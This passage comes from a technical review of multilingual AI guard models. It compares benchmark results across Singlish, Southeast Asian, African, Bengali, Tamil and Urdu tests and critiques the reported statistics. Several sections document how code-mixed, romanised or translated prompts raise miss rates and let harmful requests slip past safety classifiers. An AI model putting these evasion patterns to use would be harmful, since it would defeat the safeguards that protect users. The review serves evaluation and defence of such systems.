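| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

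AWS's F1 of 0.6 corresponds to about three correct flags among 1,027 harmful messages. (Mustafa and Wu give the Chinese score as 0.06, apparently by mistake.) Chua and colleagues don't name the tier they tested, but it was almost certainly what is now the Classic tier, which covers only English, French and Spanish. They ran every product with its default settings and cite AWS documentation from May 2025, before the Standard tier existed. The result shows how little protection a company in Singapore gets in Chinese or Tamil if it keeps the default, but it doesn't refute AWS's claims for the Standard tier.

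The adversarial messages put four of the 13 guard models at a disadvantage, but probably a small one. If a fifth of these messages were harmful ones that Llama Guard 3 had missed, removing them would raise its Singlish score from 55 to about 57. Even if it had missed all 293, the score would rise only to about 69, still ten points below Qwen3Guard's.

**The confidence intervals.** Chua and colleagues report intervals of about ±0.1 point, which is far too narrow for 1,341 items. A plausible interval follows from J, the number of correct flags divided by the number of correct flags, misses and wrongful flags together:

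F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

For AWS in Singlish, J is about 0.50, measured on just over 1,000 items, so its 95% interval is about 0.47 to 0.53. This puts F1 between roughly 64 and 69, or ±2.7 points. For the best guard models, the interval is nearly ±2 points, so the test doesn't show whether Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard is better. The published intervals are about 30 times too narrow. This would happen if the team resampled the data 1,000 times and calculated the uncertainty of the average result instead of the spread of the results. The uncertainty of the average is smaller than the spread by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

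Some low scores reflect differences between the classifier's definition of harm and the benchmark's. Llama Guard 3 has a category for defamation but none for ordinary insults, and its F1 for Singlish insults was 1.3 out of 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, judges text by whatever policy the operator writes, and Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's definitions.

The labels are also questionable. Chua and colleagues say that most guard models wrongly flag "jump down MRT track", a common way of expressing frustration that refers to Singapore's metro. But their instructions to the AI labellers use a sentence with this phrase as an example of self-harm. The instructions also classify swearing about a long queue as misconduct. A guard model that understood Singlish well enough to allow both messages could therefore score lower.

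Two raters gave GPT-4o mini's Tamil translations an average of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for Chinese and 4.1 for Malay. Poor translation might explain low Tamil scores, but Llama Guard 4 scored 13 points higher in Tamil than in Singlish. It was worse at identifying the type of harm, though, with F1 falling from 55 in Singlish to 19 in Tamil for self-harm and from 26 to 4 for violence. Qwen3Guard showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

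One explanation is that these guard models flag Tamil text when they can't interpret it. This would raise their scores on RabakBench, where a model that flagged everything would score 87. Chua and colleagues publish no false positive rates that could show whether this explanation is right.

### Separating language from culture

When a guard model fails on a Thai prompt about a Thai taboo, either the language or the taboo may be the cause. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, separated the two by pairing every item with an English version. Their benchmark covers Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and has three parts:

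- *General:* items from three English benchmarks, which Google's software translated and bilingual annotators then edited.
- *Local topics:* safe and harmful prompts that native speakers wrote about 1,338 topics, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures.
- *Local taboos:* requests for content that encourages people to do things they shouldn't do in a particular country. AI models produced these from a list of taboos, and four annotators labelled each one.

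The table gives AUPRC for prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100, first for the three parts in English and then for the same parts in the seven regional languages.

| Guard model | English: general | English: topics | English: taboos | Regional: general | Regional: topics | Regional: taboos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.0 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 45.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 97.3 | 56.7 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 47.4 |
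| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 92.2 | 98.6 | 53.8 | 85.2 | 94.9 | 41.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 88.0 | 95.3 | 45.5 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 40.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 88.5 | 37.6 | 74.5 | 83.1 | 30.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 86.6 | 40.1 | 72.5 | 75.6 | 33.8 |

Switching from English to a regional language lowered scores by five to six points on average in each part, with the worst results in Tamil and Burmese. Local names and places did little to lower scores by themselves. All six guard models scored higher on the local topics than on the general items, probably because the native writers made their prompts clearly safe or clearly harmful.

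The taboos were much harder, even in English. Scores on prompts were about 36 points lower than on the general items, but part of this drop comes from the scoring. A classifier that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items. Tasawong and colleagues labelled items "sensitive" when annotators reached no clear majority, as could happen with criticism of Thailand's royal family, and then counted sensitive prompts as safe. This lowered the share of harmful prompts, and therefore the score for random guessing. They counted sensitive responses as harmful, which has the opposite effect, and scores on responses still fell by about 21 points. The taboos are therefore harder to classify, though 36 points may overstate the difference.

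A high AUPRC score, which reflects how well a classifier ranks harmful content above safe content, also didn't guarantee accurate classification. Llama Guard 3 had one of the best scores, but its F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose towards the usual 0.5. When a harmless prompt led to a harmful response, it misjudged more than 99% of the pairs, often classifying both prompt and response as safe.

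Tasawong and colleagues also tried telling general AI models to consider the norms of the country concerned. On taboo prompts in regional languages, this raised scores by 7.3 points for a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, but lowered them by 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Llama 3.3. An instruction to respect local norms seems to help only if the model has already learned them.

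Developers can also train a guard model to score cultural fit separately from safety. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes an Arabic and English guard model that rates each response from 1 to 5 on both. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) reports that FanarGuard was trained on 468,000 labelled examples. With two scores, an operator can block a dangerous answer but rephrase one that would offend. Developers of regional guard models still rely partly on translated tests. *SEA-Guard* (2026) tests a guard model for Southeast Asia on SEA-SafeguardBench and on a test set produced by Google Translate without human checks.

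### Expert questions from six African countries

*UbuntuGuard* takes its situations from a Google-led project in which 155 experts, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions likely to expose an AI's weaknesses. The experts came from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

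The rest of the benchmark is synthetic. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an AI should handle each question, such as one on health misinformation in Nigeria. Two other AI models wrote conversations in which the AI either followed the rules or broke at least one. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into the African languages. The guard model must flag the conversations in which the AI broke a rule.

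Translation was a serious problem, especially for the rules. On an automatic quality scale of 0 to 100, the Igbo rules averaged 43 and the Yoruba rules 54. The researchers discarded every item that scored below 70, which removed three-quarters of the Igbo test set. They also dropped one language, Tumbuka. The final test has 2,307 items in ten languages. Because software could translate these items well, they may be easier than what people in those countries write.

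The table shows F1 when everything is in English, when only the conversation is in an African language, and when the rules are too.

| Model | All English | African conversation, English rules | All in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| NVIDIA's multilingual guard model | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
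| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general AI model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard can apply rules that an operator supplies, but the first four guard models in the table have fixed categories of harm, which may not include bad advice about smoking. Their low scores in English are therefore unsurprising, and the change in their scores from English to African languages is more informative.

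Joshi and colleagues based their claim that NVIDIA's guard model covers more than 20 languages partly on languages it was not trained on, such as Italian, Korean, Dutch and Danish, which all have plenty of digital text. The model scored 86.8 on UbuntuGuard in English, which shows that it could handle most of the test, but it scored about 20 points lower in African languages. If half the conversations break the rules, a program that flagged every conversation would score 67, the same as NVIDIA's model in African languages.

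The model probably flagged too much. The researchers report that it missed more violations in English than in African languages, which they interpret as a sign that multilingual training offers some protection. But if it missed fewer violations in African languages and its F1 score still fell, the number of wrongful flags must have increased.

Error rates also varied between African languages. When everything was translated, models misjudged 24% of the conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu and 42% in Luganda. Nyanja had the highest rate, at 44%, but it had only 39 test items, so its true rate could be from about 29% to 59%.

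Translating the rules also changed the scores, lowering the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's by almost 30 points and raising DynaGuard's by nearly eight. An operator who writes rules for such a guard model should test them in both languages before choosing which to use.

### Asylum questions in Farsi and English

Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, ran a small experiment on the same question. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes 30 scenarios involving asylum seekers, each in English and in a human-checked Farsi translation. One is a question about how an Iranian family can legally send money to a child abroad despite sanctions. Three AI models answered the questions. Three guard models then judged the answers against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. A Farsi-speaking author rated the same answers.

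The two policies had the same meaning, so the scores should have matched. The guard model Glider's scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of 180 answers (43%). Glider was stricter than the human rater, and in five of six comparisons its average scores were closer to the human ones under the English policy. A guard model based on GPT-5 nano, which only passes or fails an answer, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on which AI model had written the answers. Some of these differences may be random, especially for Glider, which scored each answer only once under each policy.

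FlowJudge, the third guard model, changed its score by two points or more for only three answers. But it gave nearly every answer a high score, so its consistency is not evidence that it judges Farsi well. Compared with the human rater, it overrated one AI model's Farsi answers by about 1.2 points and that model's English answers by 0.4.

The guard models also made things up. Glider criticised an answer for misusing terms that didn't appear in it, and one guard model using the Farsi policy assumed that a user was Syrian. These mistakes were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi.

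A guard model with a general policy would classify some of the dangers in this setting as harmless. Telling someone to contact their embassy is normally good advice, but for a political refugee it can lead to persecution or arrest. The policy therefore drew on an earlier evaluation, described in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026). Native speakers rated AI answers to refugee and asylum questions in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, and the failures they found became rules for the guard models.

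A guard model also can't tell from the text alone whether a law is current or a charity exists. At a conference session in June 2026, 35 participants compared AI judges with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts matched 90% of the time, but in one case search revealed a factual error that the judge without tools missed. The benefit depended on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in every run while GPT-5 nano rarely used its tools.

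### Where local and translated tests disagree

Both kinds of test show that a guard model trained mainly on English can fail almost completely in another language. WildGuard scored an F1 of 17 in Arabic on RTP-LX and 2 in Tamil on RabakBench. *FanarGuard* also found that guard models with more multilingual training do better in Arabic. Across five public benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 81 in English and 76 in Arabic, while a version of PolyGuard averaged 79 in English and 83 in Arabic.

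Rankings are less consistent. Llama Guard 3 scored six points higher than Llama Guard 4 in Joshi and colleagues' average over eight tests, and eight points higher in Tasawong and colleagues' average for prompts. On RabakBench, Llama Guard 4 scored 12 points higher. Most of that lead came from Tamil and Malay. If Llama Guard 4 got its Tamil score by flagging text it couldn't interpret, the lead is no reason to prefer it.

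The biggest difference between translated benchmarks and local tests is in the English results. A translated benchmark uses the English score as the standard, so a lower score in another language looks like a language problem. When tested on local situations, guard models often did badly in English too. PolyGuard scored 58 in English and 61 in African languages on UbuntuGuard, which would pass a parity test, but neither score is good. A buyer in Lagos or Manila should test local situations in both English and the local language. If the guard model fails in both, it probably lacks the right policy or local knowledge, and more training data in the language may not be enough to fix it.

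## Experiments with code-switching and changed scripts

Vendors list languages individually, and most benchmarks test them that way, but many people mix languages within a message. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) call this the norm for millions of social media and messaging app users in their survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*. Such messages are a problem for guard models because several parts of the system are designed to handle one language at a time.

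A language detector that gives each message a single label cannot correctly label one that is half Tamil and half English. A service that uses the label to choose a filter or a translation may then handle half of the text badly. Detectors built for mixed text also make mistakes. For the study *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) ran one on image prompts written by students in Ghana, Nigeria and India. The 15 languages it found most often after English included some, such as Greek and Russian, that the researchers excluded as implausible.

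A language model may split an unfamiliar word into tokens that carry little meaning. Romanised text makes the splitting less predictable, since variant spellings such as "chawal" and "chaval" (Hindi for "rice") can produce different tokens. But Gupta and colleagues describe work in which writing languages such as Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters helped language models, because the models' vocabularies consist largely of pieces of English words.

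The training data has the same gap. Developers train language systems, including guard models such as HaloGuard 2.0, mostly on single-language text.

### The same texts in English, Tamil and a mixture

Researchers can test whether mixing languages itself causes errors by extending the paired test of English and another language with a third version of each item that mixes the two. If the other language is Tamil, for example, a classifier that fails on both the Tamil and mixed versions probably handles Tamil poorly in general, while mixing is the likelier cause if it fails only on the mixed version.

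Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) used this design in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, with 3,017 test items in each form. They trained a multilingual language model on English examples to give each text a hate score between 0 and 1. The system allowed texts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The researchers chose these thresholds on separate English texts to minimize human reviews while allowing at most 5% of hateful texts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The table gives the results in percent.

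| | English | Mixed | Tamil only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| All texts sent to review | 13.8 | 29.7 | 63.7 |
| Decisions that differ from English | – | 26.6 | 55.7 |

Mixing changed about one decision in four, usually making it stricter. Of the harmless texts that the system allowed in English, it sent 34% to review in mixed form. Of those it sent to review in English, it flagged 28% in mixed form and allowed only 2%.

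Fewer hateful texts got through in mixed form and in Tamil, but this doesn't mean the system recognised them better, because the lower threshold sent a text to review at almost any uncertainty. Nearly two-thirds of the Tamil texts went to review. A guard model in front of a chatbot usually has no human reviewer, so it would have to pass or block these texts immediately. The study can't show how many hateful ones it would pass.

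Tamil-only text changed twice as many decisions as mixed text, which suggests that the classifier's main weakness was its poor handling of Tamil. But wrongful flags rose only in mixed text, possibly because the classifier recognises the English words and misses the Tamil ones that change their meaning. In the mixed version of "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim", the words "Muslim" and "problem" are in English but the negation is in Tamil. The system sent the English version to review but flagged the mixed one.

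The hate speech detector MetaHateBERT changed its decision for 61% of the texts, and its rate of wrongful flags rose from 3% to 44%. HateBERT, another detector, never changed a decision, but only because it sent every text to review.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a text to review whenever its English and mixed versions got different decisions. This cut wrongful flags in mixed text from 10.4% to 4.6% and raised the review rate from 29.7% to 35.5%. A live service would need to produce a second version of every message, for example with translation software, and the study didn't measure the cost or error rate of doing this.

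The study doesn't test any vendor's claim, since the main classifier had no labelled Tamil in its training data and none of the three classifiers is a commercial guard model. Software generated the mixed texts. They also contain romanised words and non-standard spellings, so the effects of mixing and spelling aren't fully separate. The researchers inspected 500 pairs and removed about a quarter of the generated texts. They acknowledge that this may have left out the hardest cases.

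### Mixed text and translated text

Kumar and colleagues compared guard models on two collections that exist in both English and mixed-language versions. The first, CSRT, contains requests meant to draw unsafe answers from AI models, and its mixed-language prompts each combine many languages. The second, Aegis, also has a fully translated version. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Guard model | CSRT: English | CSRT: mixed | Aegis: English | Aegis: mixed | Aegis: translated |
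|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 7B) | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 83.0 |
| Google text moderation (not Model Armor) | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 82.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 68.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 74.1 | 42.5 |

MD-Judge, which its developers trained mainly on English, had the second-highest score in this table on the English version of CSRT and by far the lowest on the mixed-language version. If nearly all its flags were correct, its recall fell from about 84% to about a third. DuoGuard's score seems to have fallen from 89 to 53, although two columns of its published results are apparently swapped. Llama Guard 3's score did not drop on CSRT, so mixing languages doesn't harm every guard model.

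On Aegis, 10 of the 11 guard models in the full comparison, all except Google's, scored higher on mixed text than on translated text, probably because of how the mixed text was made. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024), which introduced the mixed version, describes using a language model to replace selected words of English text with words from one other language. Much of each text therefore stayed in English, and even MD-Judge could classify most of it. A vendor that tests only such lightly mixed text could report good results for a guard model that fails when the whole message is in the other language.

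### Mixed prompts written by students

Rastogi and colleagues did the reverse, starting from mixed text that people had written. More than 500 participants at four universities submitted about 20,500 different prompts for image generators, in whatever languages they liked. About a fifth of the prompts mixed languages within a sentence. The researchers used Google Translate to turn the non-English parts into English, then ran both versions through Google's guard model ShieldGemma and the toxicity classifier Perspective API.

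| Decision | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in English, passed when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Passed in English, flagged when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Passed in both | 92.97% | 74.10% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that mixed prompts can get around safety filters. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% passed in their mixed form; for Perspective API, about 25% did. But it was almost as common for a prompt to pass in English and be flagged in its mixed form. If the test covered all of the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts, chance could explain the difference between the first two rows for either classifier. Mixing made individual decisions unreliable, but there is no clear evidence that it made either classifier more lenient overall.

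The study also can't show which decisions were right, because participants marked the generated images as harmful, not the prompts, and the organisers had encouraged prompts that read as harmless. However, some of the changed decisions were plainly false alarms. For example, a request for an image of a man holding a rope passed in English, but a classifier flagged it when the Hausa "igiya" replaced "rope".

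### Romanised text

Changing the script of a prompt can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than changing some of its words. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately with 1,351 harmful and 698 harmless Bengali prompts. Each prompt was written in Bengali script, in Bengali script with some English, Hindi or Urdu words, and in Latin letters. The table shows miss rates and false positive rates in percent.

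| Guard model | Bengali script: missed | Wrongly flagged | Mixed: missed | Wrongly flagged | Romanised: missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 10.6 | 32.3 | 9.9 | 62.9 | 4.7 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 7B) | 32.7 | 2.3 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 1.0 | 60.1 | 1.0 | 51.8 | 19.8 |

Mixing in words from another language raised each classifier's miss rate by two or three percentage points. Writing the prompts in Latin letters roughly doubled the miss rates of IndicGuard and PolyGuard, a change far too large to be chance with 1,351 harmful prompts. IndicGuard caught 70% of harmful prompts in Bengali script and 37% of the same prompts in Latin letters. Bengali is one of its ten languages, so this result bears directly on a claim of language coverage.

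Even for the most serious prompts, such as requests for help with violent crime, IndicGuard's recall fell from 84% to 49% and PolyGuard's from 84% to 56%, so disagreement over borderline content doesn't explain the drop.

Llama Guard 3 missed fewer harmful prompts in romanised form, but its false positive rate rose from 1% to 20%, so it was flagging more romanised text, both harmful and harmless. The true false positive rate may be higher, because most of the harmless prompts were product complaints that software had put into standard templates, which should be easy to recognise as harmless.

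Kabir and colleagues also asked six general AI models to classify the prompts. On average, the models labelled 47% of the harmful prompts as safe in Bengali script and 63% in Latin letters, but the increase varied widely between models. The rate rose from 47% to 49% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, from 49% to 88% for Cohere's Command A+, and from 48% to 67% for TigerLLM, even though it was built for Bengali. A model can therefore classify romanised Bengali nearly as well as Bengali script, but a buyer can't assume that a particular model does.

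*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) tested two products with much longer language lists on prompts in standard Bengali, a regional dialect, noisy spelling, romanised text and two kinds of mixed text. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard, whose developer claims support for 119 languages, had a recall of 55.2% and a false positive rate of 13.3%. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard had a recall of 41.7% and a false positive rate of 35.6%, so it flagged harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones.

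Hassan and Hossain describe a test with 204 harmful prompts, but no whole number of prompts out of 204 gives the reported 55.2%. The percentages would fit a test with 96 harmful prompts. With a sample that small, Qwen3Guard's true recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. The results also combine all six forms, so they don't show how much of the problem came from romanised text and how much from Bengali in general.

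Urdu speakers write the language in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) points out that a classifier may reach a different decision on each form. *MUTEX* (2026), a paper on a detector of toxic passages in Urdu, reports small gaps: F1 was 2.0% lower for romanised Urdu than for Urdu script, and 1.4% lower for Urdu mixed with English than for Urdu alone. Romanised text made up about 18% of the dataset, and the system converts it to Urdu script before classifying it. The detector's scores were modest on every form, however, with an F1 of about 58 on social media posts.

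### How closely the tests match real writing

Hardly anyone writes a message in ten languages, so a guard model's score on such a mixture measures its resistance to deliberate attack more than its treatment of ordinary users. For this reason, *MrGuard* (2025) tests its guard model on English combined with just one other language.

Software-generated mixtures of two languages can also be unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues explain that people who mix languages follow grammatical patterns. For example, they tend to switch where the sentence structures of the two languages match, and not between a word's root and its ending. Kabir and colleagues' software replaced words without regard to these patterns, and nobody checked the results. Their romanised prompts have a different weakness because a single AI model produced all of them, while real writers spell the same word in many ways.

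These flaws could bias the results in either direction. Ungrammatical text may be harder for a guard model to classify than natural text, while machine-made spelling may be more regular than what people type, and so easier to classify. The gap of about 30 points for romanised Bengali is strong evidence of a problem, but only a rough estimate of what Bengali speakers experience.

Human checks can make machine-generated text more realistic. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025), GPT-5 drafted romanised versions of 2,000 idioms and example sentences. Three native speakers then corrected every entry to match the informal spellings people use, and discarded any they couldn't agree on. The same method would work for safety prompts.

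Starting from real messages would be better still. The mixed-language PLACES prompts are natural, but software generated their English versions and nobody labelled the prompts themselves. A bank with Tamil-speaking customers could collect mixed messages from its own service, with permission, and have bilingual staff label them and write matching versions in English and Tamil. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between such matched versions by script and by how often the writer switches language.

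## Training experiments that show why detection falls

A benchmark can show how much harmful content a guard model misses in a language, but not why. Researchers have proposed five main causes, each at a different step of training or classification. If a harmful prompt is in Hausa, for example, the underlying language model may have been pretrained on little Hausa text. Its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may break Hausa words into many fragments. The model's internal representation of the prompt (the numbers it computes from the tokens) may then be far from that of the same prompt in English. The guard model may have been trained on few labelled harmful examples in Hausa. Finally, the prompt may use a slur or describe a crime that doesn't appear in English training data.

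These problems tend to occur in the same languages, which makes them hard to separate. Much of the evidence comes from general AI models rather than guard models.

### Pretraining text and word fragments

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares internal representations in 30 languages. A language's share of Common Crawl, a collection of web text, predicted how similar its representations were to the English ones, even after the researchers controlled for fragmentation. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) found that their safety classifier was generally more accurate in languages where the underlying AI model was better at telling positive texts from negative ones. Both results are correlations, and neither study varied the amount of pretraining text while keeping everything else the same, so the size of its effect is unknown.

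Fragmentation is easy to measure. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) tested the tokenizer of a Qwen3 model, from the family Alibaba used to build Qwen3Guard, on 111 languages. Hindi needed more than four times as many tokens as English for the same content. Some officially supported languages, such as Burmese and Odia, were far more fragmented than some unsupported ones, such as Māori.

It is less clear that fragmentation causes errors. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fragmentation with the accuracy of ten AI models in five school subjects. More fragmentation went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, 24 of which were statistically significant. But languages with little training text also tend to be more fragmented, so either the fragmentation or the shortage of text could be responsible. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, fragmentation still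 predicted similarity to English after the researchers allowed for the amount of web text in each language, but it no longer predicted the strength of the model's "assistant" signal. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) describes the effect of fragmentation on AI models' safety behaviour as unmapped.

A faulty tokenizer can also be mistaken for a shortage of data. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes software that breaks words apart at vowel signs, the marks that many South and Southeast Asian scripts attach to consonants. The Hindi word "चावल" ("rice") has one after its first letter. Collecting more Hindi text can't fix this, so a developer who assumes the problem is too little data may waste a small budget.

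One direct effect of fragmentation on guard models is that long messages may not fit. For *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) discarded every text longer than their model's 512-token limit. This removed at most 3% of the texts in a few languages, but more in heavily fragmented ones.

### Representations far from English

If a harmful prompt and its translation have similar representations, a classifier trained to flag one should also flag the other. Verma and colleagues built OmniGuard on this idea. It is a small classifier, not a separate language model, and its input is the internal representations of the AI model it protects, in this case Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

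An AI model computes new representations at each of its layers, so the researchers had to choose one. They took sentences in 53 languages and 20 ciphers (such as English with every letter shifted by one) and calculated a score for each layer:

U-Score = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

If a layer gives English sentences an average similarity of 0.8 to their Hausa translations and 0.3 to unrelated Hausa sentences, its U-Score is the difference, 0.5, and it represents meaning in much the same way in both languages. The score was highest at layer 57 of 81. The researchers then trained the classifier on 2,800 English examples, which they had translated into 28 other languages and eight of the ciphers.

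To check their choice of layer 57, the researchers trained the same classifier on three other layers. It averaged 73% accuracy on four toxicity tests with layer 57, and 59% to 68% with the others. This is the most direct evidence that shared representations help. It doesn't prove that distance from English causes the errors, because layers also differ in how much of a text's meaning they capture.

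Verma and colleagues report the following accuracy in percent:

| Guard model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 |
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| WildGuard | 81.4 | 43.5 |

OmniGuard lost less than three points in low-resource languages, while PolyGuard lost 15. But many of the tests contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure how often a classifier flags harmless text. On two translated sets that also contain harmless text, OmniGuard scored slightly lower than PolyGuard (76.7% against 78.3%, and 75.1% against 76.5%). Part of OmniGuard's advantage may therefore come from flagging more text, whether harmful or not.

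### Few labelled examples

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that a guard model can fail outside English, even if it can reason in other languages, because training never had it distinguish safe from unsafe content in those languages. Joshi and colleagues' comparison of English-only and nine-language labels supports this.

*MrGuard* reports a bigger gain from much less data, but changes several things at once. Its developers started with 30,000 English examples and added about 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. They also trained the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table compares its F1 with those of two guard models trained only on English. "Held-out" languages are those MrGuard had no safety training in, such as Hindi and Swahili.

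| Guard model | English examples | Reasoning | RTP-LX: MrGuard's languages | RTP-LX: held-out | MultiJail: MrGuard's languages | MultiJail: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 30,000 | No | 53.5 | 37.2 | 53.0 | 19.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 127,000 | Yes | 78.5 | 61.4 | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| MrGuard | 30,000 | Yes | 91.0 | 86.9 | 97.4 | 96.2 |

Aegis 2.0 and MrGuard share an underlying model and English training data. MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so F1 scores on it can be converted directly to recall. In the held-out languages, Aegis 2.0 caught about 10% of the prompts and MrGuard about 93%. GuardReasoner caught about 64% without any labelled examples outside English, so a lack of such labels can't fully explain Aegis 2.0's low recall. Reasoning may have helped GuardReasoner, but so may having four times as much English data.

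MrGuard's developers tested some parts of its training separately. Without the final stage, in which the model earned rewards for correct verdicts, F1 fell by three to five points on three benchmarks. Most of MrGuard's lead over Aegis 2.0 was therefore already present after ordinary training on labelled examples with reasoning. The comparison can't show whether the labelled examples or the reasoning mattered more.

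MrGuard's RTP-LX result in held-out languages is also weaker than it looks, since flagging everything would score about 86 by that benchmark's usual labels.

### Local meanings

*IndicGuard* can be used to test whether knowledge of local harms transfers less well than knowledge of general ones. Its developers trained it on English and ten Indian languages, then tested it on six others: Assamese, Dogri, Konkani, Maithili, Nepali and Sanskrit. They describe the loss on the six as 4–8%, but their tables show larger losses, from about 4 points of F1 in Nepali to 13 in Konkani. They averaged F1 slightly differently for the two groups of languages, however.

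They also conclude that culture-specific harms are inherently harder to transfer. The averages don't clearly support this:

| Type of item | Trained languages | Held-out languages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harms, prompts | 86.7 | 77.8 | 9.0 |
| Culture-specific, prompts | 85.2 | 77.8 | 7.3 |
| General harms, responses | 86.9 | 79.9 | 7.0 |
| Culture-specific, responses | 82.5 | 74.2 | 8.2 |

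Culture-specific responses were harder to classify than general ones in every language, but moving to a new language lowered performance by about the same amount for both types. Because the culture-specific items are machine translations of a shared Hindi set, the test can't show how well a classifier handles a slur that exists only in Konkani.

Bansal and Mishra's guard model did poorly on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local cultures that weren't machine-translated. The larger version had an F1 of 56.8, which means it caught about 40% of the questions.

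Generating local examples is difficult too. MrGuard used an AI model to rewrite translated prompts with local slang, places and institutions. One native speaker per language then rated 100 examples from 0 (the safety label no longer fits) to 2 (the label still fits and the meaning is unchanged). In Arabic, plain translations averaged 1.98 and the most localised versions averaged 1.32.

### Training on 13 languages and claiming 100

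CREST is the clearest example of a language coverage claim that depends on transfer between languages. Bansal and Mishra, of the AI security company Repello AI, trained it on 13 languages and state that it supports 100. The larger of its two versions has about 0.5 billion parameters.

They chose the 13 languages by grouping all 100. They translated the MultiJail prompts into each language and ran them through XLM-R, the multilingual model on which they built CREST. They then averaged each language's representations into one point and used a clustering program to sort the points into eight groups. Some groups follow language families, such as the one with Spanish, French and Galician, while others are looser, such as the one with Georgian, Turkish and Arabic. From each group, the researchers took one or two languages with plenty of data and translated about 30,000 labelled English examples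 into them.

The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 84.8 over six benchmarks in 11 lower-resource languages that were not in its safety training data, compared with 86.3 in English. It scored about the same in French, Italian and Portuguese, which were also not in that data, as in German and Spanish, which were.

These averages make transfer look almost free, but four of the six benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. Separating the two kinds of benchmark gives a different picture:

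| Language | Average of six | RedTeam2K (harmful only) | Aegis 2.0 test (mixed) | JBB-Behaviors (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 86.3 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 87.6 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 74.4 |

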